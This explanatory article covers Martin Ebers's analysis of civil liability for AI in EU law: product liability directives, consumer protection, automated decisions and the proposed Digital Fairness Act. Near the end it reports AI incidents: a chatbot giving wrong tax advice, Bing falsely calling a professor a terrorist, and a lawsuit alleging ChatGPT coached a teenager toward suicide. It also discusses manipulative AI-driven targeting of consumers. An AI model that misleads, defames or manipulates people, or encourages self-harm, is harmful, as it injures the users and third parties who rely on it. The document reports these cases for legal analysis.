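# Martin Ebers on civil liability for AI systems in EU law

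## Why, in Ebers's view, did older EU law often fail people harmed by AI?

Civil liability is the part of private law that decides who must pay when a person's conduct or product causes someone else loss. In the European Union most of it is national law. The large exception is liability for defective products, which common European rules have governed since 1985. AI systems fit those rules poorly. Between 2022 and 2025 the EU replaced them, proposed and then withdrew a separate law on AI liability, and adopted the AI Act, a regulation that sets safety and other requirements for AI systems. The legal scholar Martin Ebers has written on all of these.

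Ebers is president of the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association, and teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Tartu's staff list, in a copy from June 2026, lists him as a half-time visiting professor, while Örebro University's *Martin Ebers* profile gives his title as professor and the RAILS website gives it as associate professor. He is also a visiting professor at Örebro in Sweden, where a five-year Wallenberg Foundation grant has supported his research team since 2022. His two most relevant works here are *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and EU Consumer Law* (Ebers, 2021), which surveyed the gaps in the law as of February 2021, and a later chapter in German in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* ("New European Product Liability"), a volume edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025). Örebro's publication list also includes a 2025 journal article on how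 liability for AI changes from 9 December 2026.

### Who sues whom, and on what basis

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst gives the example of a smart garden watering system that floods the premises. The fault may lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or in weather data from yet another provider.

The owner may have a contractual claim, which rests on what the seller agreed to supply. If the water also ruins the cellar of a neighbour who has no contract with any of these companies, the neighbour needs a non-contractual claim, which doesn't require any past dealings with the defendant. The neighbour can bring that claim against the manufacturer or the operator, the person or business that runs the system.

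Under fault-based liability, defendants are liable only if they acted carelessly or intentionally. Strict liability does not depend on fault, though some lawyers use the term more broadly than others. Wendehorst would reserve it for regimes that require little beyond causation, such as those many countries have for aircraft, railways and motor vehicles. Product liability requires a defect but not fault, so she calls it "defect liability". Ebers follows the more common usage and calls product liability strict.

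Much then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if nobody can establish a fact. If the neighbour bears the burden and cannot find out whether the valve, the sensor or the data feed caused the flood, the neighbour gets no compensation.

A directive is an EU law that member states must turn into national law. The neighbour would sue in a national court under a national statute (in Germany, the *Produkthaftungsgesetz*), but the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the underlying directive is interpreted. Product liability is fully harmonised, so national laws may depart from the directive only where it allows. National tort law, the general law of non-contractual wrongs, covers claims outside the directive's scope.

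### The 1985 Directive

Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) makes producers liable, even if they were not at fault, when a defective product kills or injures someone or damages their property. Its successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), covers only products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so the 1985 Directive still applies to earlier products. A claim under the 1985 Directive lapses ten years after the product went into circulation unless the victim has sued by then, which means courts could receive new claims under it until late 2036.

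In 2021 Ebers called it "currently unclear" whether the 1985 Directive was adequate for AI. He took the weaknesses he listed largely from a 2019 expert group report and a 2020 European Commission report. His contribution was to bring them together and connect them to the rest of consumer law.

He begins with whether software is a product. The 1985 Directive covers movable things and electricity, and lawyers disputed whether that includes a program supplied without a physical carrier. The doubt was perhaps smaller than his list suggests, since Clemens Danda, who wrote the opening chapter of the 2025 volume, reports that most commentators already counted software as a product. Still, while the law was unsettled, a defendant could dispute the point before anyone examined what the system did. The question also matters more as the number of contributors grows. The neighbour can sue the maker of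 a physical watering system without settling whether the code inside it is a product, but a company that sold only the control app could deny being a producer.

Services are a clearer gap because the 1985 Directive does not cover them, for which Ebers cites a 2011 Court of Justice judgment concerning a hospital in Besançon. The Directive therefore excludes companies that provide real-time data, data access, analytics tools or machine-learning libraries, unless they manufacture a product as part of their service. Each country decides whether similar strict rules apply to them. His 2025 chapter adds "software as a service", where customers use a program over the internet. In the watering example, even if a false weather report had caused the whole flood, the neighbour would have no product liability claim against the company that supplied it.

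A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and Ebers also argues that consumers and courts find this level increasingly hard to establish for AI. He explains the difficulty more fully when discussing contracts, where he observes that a learning system can change with experience, so nobody can fix its quality at a single moment. Yet the 1985 Directive makes the producer answer only for defects that were present when the product went into circulation. The 2025 chapter criticises it for ignoring both later learning and the control that manufacturers often keep over a product after sale. A victim could reasonably reply that a system able to learn dangerous behaviour was defective from the first day, but this argument requires evidence about how the manufacturer set up the learning process, which few victims have.

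These difficulties make it harder for victims to prove their claims. Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage is usually easy to prove. To prove a defect, the victim must show what was wrong inside a system whose workings may be opaque even to experts. Wendehorst explains that machine learning makes this worse, because it is hard to say why the software behaved as it did, and harder still to trace the behaviour to a feature of the code that can be called a defect. Causation is hard to prove because of what Ebers, borrowing a term from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, calls the "many hands problem". Sensors, data feeds and connected devices from different companies all shape the result, and each company can blame the others. If the system continues to learn, the version an expert examines after the accident may no longer behave like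 the one the manufacturer released.

Even if the victim manages all this, the producer may still have the development-risks defence of Article 7(e), which excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered given the state of science and technology when the product went into circulation. Ebers only lists the defence, but it is clear why it would appeal to AI manufacturers, since opaque and changing systems do produce behaviour that no one foresaw. Manufacturers can also argue that a failure was undiscoverable before release because so many parts may interact. It is less certain that the defence would often succeed, because it depends on whether the defect was discoverable, and a manufacturer who knows that systems of this type make unpredictable errors may struggle to call such an error unknowable. Member states could also exclude it. Wendehorst thinks the defence moves product liability some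 way towards fault.

The 1985 Directive also covers only death, personal injury and damage to privately used property, with a €500 threshold for property damage. Ebers notes that it does not cover the loss of data, a typical harm from digital products.

### The careful operator

A victim who wants to sue the operator has to rely on national tort law. Ebers draws on a comparison of 19 member states by the European Parliament's research service, which found broadly the same approach in all of them, with fault as the general rule and strict liability limited to a narrow set of exceptions.

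Ebers argues that a fault claim requires a person who acted carelessly, and that harm becomes harder to trace to such a person as an AI system makes more of the decisions. An operator that can show it took every necessary precaution will therefore escape liability for the system's unpredictable behaviour, and the victim will bear the loss even though nobody disputes which system caused it.

Ebers concludes that operators "can only be held accountable if there is strict liability", but he narrows this claim in a footnote to the same passage. Operators should still have to select, operate, monitor and maintain their systems properly, and should pay if they culpably fail to. A gardening firm that kept a watering system running with a sensor it knew to be broken, for example, would be liable under ordinary rules. The gap is therefore limited to unforeseeable behaviour in a system that its operator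 looked after well. Victims may also struggle to prove that an operator was at fault, since the operator holds the maintenance records.

In most countries, national strict liability applies only to predetermined cases, such as dangerous activities, animals, certain things, or the acts of people for whom one is responsible. Ebers considers it unclear "in all legal systems" whether courts could fill the gap by extending these rules to AI, directly or by analogy.

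Ebers was too pessimistic about some machines. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, points out that French law imposes strict liability for things in general, and he finds it evident that digital systems with a physical form qualify. Keepers of cars in France and Germany are strictly liable whether a person or an algorithm drives. Germany removed any remaining doubt with an act on autonomous driving in July 2021, a few months after Ebers finished his article. The uncertainty Ebers describes was real for software without a physical form and for machines outside the categories listed for strict liability, such as a cleaning robot in a German shop.

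### Would strict liability have helped?

Manufacturers were already strictly liable, that is, liable without fault, but this may not have helped victims much when the product's design was unsafe or its warnings were inadequate. In a footnote to his 2025 chapter, Ebers concedes that strict product liability and fault-based liability run "largely parallel" (translated from the German) in such cases. The manufacturer is liable only if there is a defect, and one can mostly restate a defect of this sort as a breach of duty: the manufacturer should have designed the product differently or warned people better.

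The concession matters more for AI than for most goods. Strict liability most clearly helps victims when a single item leaves the factory in worse condition than it was designed to be, because they can compare it with the others. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a dispute over AI will usually concern its design, its training or its instructions. The victim then has to show what a better manufacturer would have done, which is close to what they would have to prove in a fault claim.

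In *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*, the French law professor Borghetti (2019) goes further, writing in a passage Ebers quotes that "defectiveness is not an adequate basis for liability", since victims will usually find a flaw in an algorithm too hard or too costly to prove. If he is right, adding software to the definition of a product would not solve the main problem.

Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, thinks the concept of defect can be saved. She proposes separate standards for different types of defect and a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Courts would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable for an autonomous system. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows how safe an AI system ought to be, but it does less for the neighbour with the flooded cellar, who would now need evidence about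 failure rates and possible alternative designs. Borghetti's objection about cost still applies unless the law also gives victims access to the manufacturer's documents or shifts the burden of proof.

Wagner instead focuses on who can prevent the harm. The user of an autonomous system has little influence over its behaviour. Someone riding in a self-driving car is in much the same position as a bus passenger, who doesn't have to pay for the bus's accidents. The manufacturer programs the system and usually keeps some control through updates, so Wagner thinks the threat of liability should fall on the manufacturer, where it can lead to safer products. He accepts that strict liability might persuade operators to use a risky system less often, but he thinks manufacturers can achieve the same effect by charging according to use, as motor insurers already do. Operators would stay liable for fault,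 and under any strict liability rules that already cover their type of machine.

Wagner's position conflicts with Ebers's less than it first appears to. Both see a gap in operator liability. Ebers does not argue in the 2021 article for closing it with general strict liability for operators, and Wagner would leave much of it open. Wagner's case is strong for private users but weaker for a business that decides where to deploy a system and what data to feed it. It also assumes that claims against manufacturers are effective. A victim who cannot prove a defect gains nothing from a rule that sends every claim to the manufacturer, so Wagner needs an answer to Borghetti's problem at least as much as Ebers does.

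### Reform proposals, 2017 to 2022

The European Parliament opened the reform debate in 2017 with a resolution on robotics that suggested legal personhood for robots. Wagner rejects this idea because a robot without money would merely shield its makers and operators from liability. In November 2019 the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for operators of especially dangerous AI, product liability for faulty updates, easier proof and some compulsory insurance. Parliament followed in October 2020 with a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed a revised product liability directive, which became the 2024 Directive, and a separate AI Liability Directive to ease proof in fault-based claims. It withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

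## What rights does consumer law give people who buy or deal with AI systems?

If someone who loses money because of an AI system has a contract with a business, or is about to make one, EU consumer law gives them rights beyond claims in tort or for defective products. Ebers devotes most of his 2021 article to these rights and separates two situations. In the first, a business uses AI internally, for example to choose advertisements, set prices, score credit applicants or handle complaints, and the main question is whether it treated its customers fairly. In the second, the business sells the AI system itself, perhaps inside a car, a translation service or a vacuum cleaner, and the question is whether the system was as good as the buyer could expect.

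### Manipulative design and targeted advertising

Companies can profile their customers in detail and tailor advertising, prices and contract terms to each of them. Ebers and Navas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*, warn that this lets companies exploit a person's biases or willingness to pay. Companies can also use "dark patterns", which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by requiring one click to start a subscription but ten to cancel it.

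The main EU law against manipulating consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Ebers finds it weak for two reasons. A practice counts as "aggressive" only if the trader exerts pressure, and subtle nudging rarely involves any. The Directive also judges practices by their effect on an average consumer or on one who is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. A trader whose software detects that a customer is tired or short of money can exploit a temporary weakness that fits neither description. Ebers doesn't expect general contract law to help much either, because doctrines such as duress, mistake and misrepresentation rarely fit conduct that is hard to classify as either informing people or manipulating them.

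Ebers may have underrated the Directive. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but that the need for complex legal assessments has held regulators back. Consumers have also gained a right to seek remedies themselves since Ebers wrote. Article 11a of the Directive, which has applied since May 2022, entitles people harmed by an unfair practice to remedies that include compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. They still have to show that the practice was unfair, and someone who never learns that a company targeted them is unlikely to sue.

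In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a draft regulation that would apply directly in every member state, in place of 27 sets of national rules. The draft would largely resolve Ebers's complaint about pressure, because Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not the trader exerts pressure. An annex would also ban ten dark patterns outright. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the prohibition would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

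The draft only partly addresses consumer vulnerability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the draft's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might well qualify, but ordinary tiredness late at night probably would not, although a profiling system could detect this kind of passing weakness.

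Behavioural advertising would change less. Article 12 would stop traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people they are reasonably sure are minors, and from using sensitive data, such as health data, to target anyone. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a wider ban in its impact assessment, covering personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. Adults targeted using ordinary shopping data would therefore still depend mostly on the general rules. Traders would mainly have to let users turn off addictive features, including autoplay and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Commission rejected the option of turning such features off by default partly to avoid disrupting business models.

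The Commission's draft is not yet law, so the 2005 Directive still applies. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the Commission published the draft, and *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still listed it among the Commission's proposals on 23 November. The new rules would apply twelve months after they enter into force.

In *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act: Two Worlds Apart?*, a chapter published in October 2024, Ebers examines whether the AI Act sufficiently addresses consumers' interests and how it fits into existing consumer law. He covers the Act's prohibited practices, its treatment of generative AI, its requirements for high-risk and low-risk systems, and its enforcement. Both the Act and consumer law restrict manipulation, but their thresholds differ. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the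 Act has prohibited manipulative AI techniques and the exploitation of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A shop that nudges each customer into spending ten euros too much may therefore breach consumer law without meeting Article 5's harm threshold.

### Disclosure and automated decisions

Customers could more easily challenge a price or score if they knew how an algorithm had set it. Ebers suggests that the law could require traders to disclose, before a contract is made, their use of such a system, its main characteristics and its logic. In 2021 he found only parts of such a duty in existing law. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader that personalises a price by automated decision-making must say so, but need not explain how it calculated the price. Search engines must publish the main parameters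 behind their rankings. Traders must also describe the main characteristics of what they sell, but he considers these general duties too vague to establish what a trader must reveal about AI.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ebers argues that a court would apply the GDPR to the decision but national law to the validity of any resulting contract, because the GDPR was not meant to harmonise contract law. Article 8(3) makes this explicit for the rules on children's consent, and he applies the same principle to all breaches. He therefore rejects the arguments that the contract might be void if Article 22 is a prohibition, or that the consumer might be able to cancel it if Article 22 is only a right that individuals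 can choose to exercise.

Ebers also thinks Article 22 has little practical significance. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. It covers only decisions taken "solely" by automated means, and most algorithmic procedures still involve a human at some point.

The Court of Justice has since weakened the argument about human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank clerk who merely acts on the score doesn't take the process outside Article 22. This comes close to the view of the legal scholar Lee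 Bygrave, whom Ebers cites in a footnote, that a decision is automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result. Credit scoring can still be lawful under the exceptions, but Ebers's assessment is now too dismissive when applied to scoring, one of the most common uses of AI on consumers.

His view on the validity of contracts has held up better. The Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, but it didn't decide what happens to a contract made in breach of it. National law could still attach its own consequences. The German Civil Code, for example, makes transactions that breach a statutory prohibition void unless the statute implies otherwise. The question matters little to a rejected loan applicant, who has no contract to set aside. A claim for compensation under Article 82 GDPR is more promising, though the applicant must prove that the breach caused damage.

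*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, helps such applicants obtain evidence. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that such a customer can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment fills part of the gap Ebers found, but customers must ask for the explanation and receive it only after the decision. It may also help people who suspect discrimination by an algorithm, a problem that Ebers thought neither equality law nor data protection law could solve.

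### When AI causes a breach of contract

If a shop's automated ordering system sends a customer a laptop with half the promised memory, the customer can have the problem fixed, get a price reduction or end the contract. Directive 2019/771 provides these remedies for goods, and Directive 2019/770 provides them for digital content and digital services. The shop is liable even if it was not at fault and nobody could have foreseen the system's mistake, so Ebers regards these remedies as a form of strict liability.

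Both directives, however, leave damages to national law. If the customer loses a paid job because the laptop cannot run the necessary software, the result may depend on the country. English and Irish law generally impose strict liability for breach of contract, French law excuses the trader in cases of force majeure, and German law requires fault but presumes it unless the trader proves otherwise. Ebers doubts that a trader would have to pay under a fault or force majeure rule if the AI system's error was unforeseeable and unavoidable.

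Consumers' rights may depend on how lawyers classify the system. On the predominant view, software is a tool, so a court looks at how the people who used it behaved. Ebers calls this problematic for autonomous systems, because the more the machine does, the less there is to blame a person for. A growing number of scholars would instead treat the system as an agent and hold the trader responsible for it, much as an employer is responsible for staff. A shop could then not escape liability by replacing a warehouse worker with software. Ebers does not expressly adopt this approach, which he says leads to strict liability in most cases.

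One weakness of the analogy is that liability for helpers commonly depends on whether the helper acted carelessly, and software cannot be careless. Courts would need a substitute test, such as whether a competent employee would have made the same mistake. That test works for sending out the wrong laptop but less well for tasks that no employee could perform, such as setting a million individual prices. Some scholars would go further and give autonomous systems limited legal capacity, but Wagner's objection to legal personhood for robots also applies to this proposal.

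A trader might also try to exclude damages in its standard terms. Such a clause must first be valid under national contract law, and it must also pass the fairness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the trader fails to perform. Since its *Invitel* judgment of 2012, the Court of Justice has treated this list as an essential element in assessing fairness. Ebers thinks the Court could develop common European limits on disclaimers for AI.

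Consumers, too, have begun to use AI to make contracts. National law determines whether an AI system's message counts as its user's offer or acceptance. In its March 2026 checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC asked lawmakers to clarify the rules on AI contracting. Kitson (2026), in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, reports that the proposed Act would give consumers clearer rights when an AI agent buys for them. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough.

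### When the consumer buys an AI system

A buyer's rights depend on whether the product conforms to the contract and the law. It normally needs both subjective conformity, which means matching what the parties agreed, and objective conformity, which means meeting the legal requirements for any comparable product. Those requirements include fitness for its normal purpose and the quality, functionality and security that a consumer can reasonably expect.

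The parties can agree on a higher standard than the objective one, but they can agree on a lower one only if the trader specifically tells the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. Ebers concludes that a trader cannot lower the standard by calling a product "beta software" or warning in its terms that the system is unpredictable. Neither identifies a particular characteristic, and accepting a long list of standard terms does not count as separate acceptance. A seller could, however, warn that a robot vacuum doesn't recognise black carpets and ask the buyer to tick a separate box.

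It is harder to say what the objective standard requires. Ebers points out that a new type of AI system has no established level of "normal" performance, and that in 2021 there were no legal rules or technical standards specifically for AI. Industry codes of conduct mostly describe how a company should organise its work, not how good the product must be, and standards can quickly become outdated. A system that keeps learning may also give different results for the same input at different times. The AI Act now provides for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but these mainly serve its requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary vacuum cleaners.

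Because of these difficulties, Ebers wonders whether a subjective standard would have been better for digital content, as the Commission originally proposed in 2015. That would have been worse for consumers, because a trader that writes the contract could then promise very little, which the rule against "beta software" clauses prevents. The objective standard is also easier to apply to familiar products than he suggests, since people can tell that a vacuum cleaner should pick up dust without consulting a technical standard for machine learning.

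### A vacuum cleaner that gets worse

Suppose a consumer buys a smart vacuum cleaner from an electronics shop. It works well for eight months. The manufacturer then installs an update over the internet, and the machine starts to miss a third of the floor.

If a software update from the manufacturer is faulty, the buyer can bring a claim against the shop that sold the product. Directive 2019/771 covers software that a product needs to function, provided the seller supplies it under the sales contract. Ebers calls this a "one-stop mechanism". If the buyer separately buys a navigation app from another company, that company is responsible for faults in the app under Directive 2019/770. An online marketplace is liable under these rules only if it is the buyer's contractual partner, unless national law goes further.

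The buyer must usually prove that the machine is not in conformity. In *Faber* (2015), a case about a car that caught fire, the Court of Justice held that a consumer need not prove the cause. Ebers stresses that the buyer must still show that the product falls short of the required standard, not just that something doesn't work. For a vacuum cleaner the difference is small, because cleaning maps from before and after the update, together with the advertised performance, could be enough evidence.

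*Faber* also makes two of the obstacles Ebers lists less serious. He expects consumers to struggle because many companies contribute to a smart product and because its software is opaque, but these mainly make it hard to tell why the machine failed, and the buyer doesn't have to explain that. The machine's continued learning is harder to overcome, since a buyer may have no record of how well it cleaned when it was new.

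If a lack of conformity appears within one year of delivery, the law presumes that it existed on delivery unless the seller proves otherwise. This helps the buyer when a weakness in the original software comes to light late, but it helps less here because the seller can point to the eight months in which the machine worked well.

The buyer then has to rely on Article 7(3) of Directive 2019/771, which Ebers does not discuss. It requires the seller to ensure that the consumer receives the updates needed to keep the product in conformity for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect. An update that spoils a working machine arguably breaches this duty. If the contract also includes a continuous digital service, such as online mapping, the seller is liable for problems that arise with that service for at least two years after delivery, and has to prove that the service was in conformity. The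 law therefore allows some digital products to be assessed over a period, which partly answers Ebers's objection that nobody can determine a learning system's quality at a single moment.

The buyer can first demand a free repair or replacement. Repair might mean a corrected update or a return to the old version. A replacement would be useless if it ran the same faulty software. If the seller refuses or does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the buyer can reduce the price or, unless the problem is minor, return the machine for a refund.

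None of these remedies covers the cost of a vase that the vacuum cleaner knocks over after the update. The directives leave that claim to national rules on damages, which Ebers considers hardly compatible with the directives' aim of a high level of consumer protection. The owner could also consider a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but would have to show that the vacuum cleaner was unsafe, and merely leaving dust behind does not make it unsafe.

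## Which AI harms does the new Product Liability Directive cover, and would the AI Liability Directive have covered the rest?

The 2024 Directive keeps strict liability for defective products and extends it to more products, companies and kinds of loss. Ebers compares the two directives in his 2025 chapter. Four of the changes he identifies matter most here.

| | 1985 Directive | What the 2024 Directive adds |
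|---|---|---|
| Products | Movable things and electricity | Software, including AI systems; digital manufacturing files, such as templates for 3D printers; related digital services |
| Liable parties | Manufacturer and importer, with the supplier as a fallback | Software makers, manufacturers' authorised representatives, fulfilment companies and some online platforms |
| Time at which a defect counts | When the product went into circulation | Also later, while the manufacturer keeps control of the product |
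| Protected interests | Life, health and privately used property, with a €500 threshold for property | Medically recognised psychological harm; data not used for professional purposes; no threshold |

A related service is a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. Ebers lists these services as products, whereas *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats them as components. This classification helps the neighbour whose cellar flooded because a smart watering system received a false weather report. If the manufacturer built the weather company's feed into the system, and the feed made the system unsafe, the neighbour can now sue both companies.

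The answer is different if the owner connected another weather service without the manufacturer's consent. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making such a connection possible or recommending a brand, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper by seven law professors including Wendehorst and Borghetti.

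Victims can also sue more companies when the manufacturer is outside the EU. These are the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if the EU has neither, the fulfilment company that stored and shipped the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name any of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace that looks to consumers like the seller. These rules work better for physical goods than for downloaded software, because no fulfilment company stores or ships an app.

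The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

### The starting date

Article 2(1) covers products that reach the market or enter service "after 8 December 2026". The original text had 9 December, which would have left products first supplied that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date and appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026.

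Member states must transpose the Directive by 9 December. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, commented in January on the government's bill (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Hausding announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October (*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the Bundestag passed the act that week, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). On 1 December, Nicolas reported that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

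### Updates, learning and modification

Suppose a robot lawnmower is safe when it leaves the factory, but after an update it no longer stops for obstacles and injures someone. The manufacturer is liable under the 2024 Directive because it still controlled the mower's software.

Ebers describes this control in terms of what manufacturers do, such as sending an update, altering the product or approving someone else's alteration. The definition in Article 4(5) is broader and includes the mere ability to supply updates. Under Article 11(2), manufacturers also remain liable if they fail to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe, so a company that could have fixed a dangerous flaw remotely but did nothing may have to pay compensation. This may matter more than liability for bad updates to people whose devices manufacturers neglect to update.

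Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Ebers points to recital 32 of the Directive's explanatory preamble, under which manufacturers are liable for harm from unexpected behaviour that a system develops. The European Law Institute reasons that a system usually learns something dangerous because of how its manufacturer designed it, so the ability to learn can itself be the defect. The new rules largely answer Ebers's complaint that the 1985 Directive didn't account for later learning. Manufacturers still aren't liable for every mistake a system learns, because the victim must show that the system was less safe than the public can expect, and the Institute notes that software errors are to a large extent unavoidable.

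A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer itself. A firm that retrains a general image-recognition system to detect tumours would probably count as one. Ebers uses the AI Act's test, under which a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and the change affects the system's compliance.

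This test works for high-risk systems, but most other AI systems never undergo such an assessment. Courts will need to apply other product safety rules to those systems, or the fallback test in the 2024 Directive. The fallback test is met if the change altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also created a new hazard, changed the existing one or increased the risk.

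### Software that gives harmful advice

*Krone* (C-65/20), decided in 2021, concerned an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction, but the Court of Justice refused to treat the newspaper as a defective product. Recital 13 of the 2024 Directive likewise excludes information from the definition of a product, so the maker of a medical chatbot might argue that its answers are only information.

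Ebers rejects the comparison because a newspaper carries information it did not produce, whereas diagnostic software, his main example, processes a patient's data and generates the diagnosis. The software is defective if it generates wrong diagnoses when people are entitled to expect better.

The European Law Institute agrees and tests the idea on variants of the horseradish case. If a social media platform only displays a user's recipe with a typing error, it is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's own AI system composes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform can be liable as the manufacturer of that system. The Institute considers that the platform can also be liable if the system has wrongly learned to show only the recipe with the longest treatment time, even though a person wrote that recipe.

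In that last case the software produces only a selection, so Ebers's distinction between carrying and producing information does not settle it. The Institute's approach is more complete, but courts may find it hard to apply because every search engine and news feed selects content. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty when they quote a website word for word. Ebers also limits his argument to software that generates output "at least" in the way diagnostic tools do (translated from the German), with an algorithm written for the task. It is less certain that the argument covers a general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer a medical question.

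### AI in the cloud

Ebers finds the Directive contradictory on whether an AI system is a product when people use it over the internet without receiving a copy. Recital 13 includes software that customers access through the cloud or as "software as a service". Yet recital 17 excludes services as such, and Article 4(3) seems to cover digital services only if they are connected to a product, perhaps even a physical one. He concludes that only the Court of Justice can resolve this. Danda, writing in the same volume, is more confident and expects the Directive to apply to both standalone and cloud-based software.

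The European Law Institute proposes to distinguish products from services by asking who is using the software. Someone who drives their own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses one. For software, the Institute would consider who chose the program, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the result. A companion chatbot is a product under this test because its users do all of these things. When a hospital uses an AI system to examine a patient's tissue, the developer supplies a product to the hospital, and the hospital provides a service to the patient.

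This removes most of the contradiction. Article 4(3) defines which services count as components of another product, but it does not limit which software can be a product in its own right. A cloud chatbot can therefore be a product without being attached to a physical one. Ebers is still right that the Court must make the final decision, and the Institute presents its test as tentative.

Companies that provide a service may also be liable for software they developed for their own use. The Institute relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which the Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that one Danish public hospital had made for use in another. By analogy, a social media company could be liable for its own content-moderation system. However, the Institute doubts that the Court would separate software from a service so closely interwoven with it.

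### The harms that stay outside

Ebers thinks the limits on recoverable damage probably matter more in practice than the cloud dispute. The Directive compensates only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. A similar claim in Europe could meet the damage requirement because it concerns a death. The family would still have to establish that the chatbot was defective and caused the death, which the European Law Institute expects to be difficult where an AI system's output led a person to act.

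Discrimination, violations of personality rights, pure economic loss and damage to business property remain outside. Personality rights protect interests such as a person's reputation and control over their image. Ebers gives six examples from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, including these four:

- TurboTax's chatbot gave incorrect tax advice.
- Microsoft's Bing falsely accused a professor of being a terrorist.
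- A company sold more than 6,000 pieces of incorrect information about job seekers.
- Automated AI trading cost investors 20 million dollars.

Ebers writes that none of these incidents entitles the victims to compensation under the 2024 Directive. That is correct for the losses he describes, but the Directive excludes less than his list suggests. Under recital 24, such harms should not trigger liability on their own. But if the false accusation gave the professor a medically certified psychological condition that could require treatment, the professor could claim for that condition and the financial losses it caused.

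The line between financial loss and damage to data is also uncertain. Danda argues that the Directive may cover digital assets, since it does not restrict the kinds of private data it protects. Someone who loses a private cryptocurrency holding because faulty software deletes the access key might therefore have a claim. The investors on Ebers's list would not, because they lost money on bad trades and their data was not damaged.

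The Directive excludes property only if it is used "exclusively" for professional purposes, so a freelance designer could claim for a laptop that the family also uses. The rule for data omits the word "exclusively", and the European Law Institute concludes that it protects only data in purely private use. On that reading, if a faulty program destroyed the laptop and its contents, the designer could recover the value of the laptop but not of files used both at home and at work.

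Six selected incidents cannot show how often AI causes these kinds of harm, but the Institute supports Ebers's broader conclusion that many typical AI harms remain uncompensated under the Directive. The Institute adds manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people to those harms. The victims may still have claims under other rules, because the 2024 Directive leaves contract law, data protection law and other national liability rules intact. TurboTax's customers could claim under their contract, and the job seekers under the GDPR.

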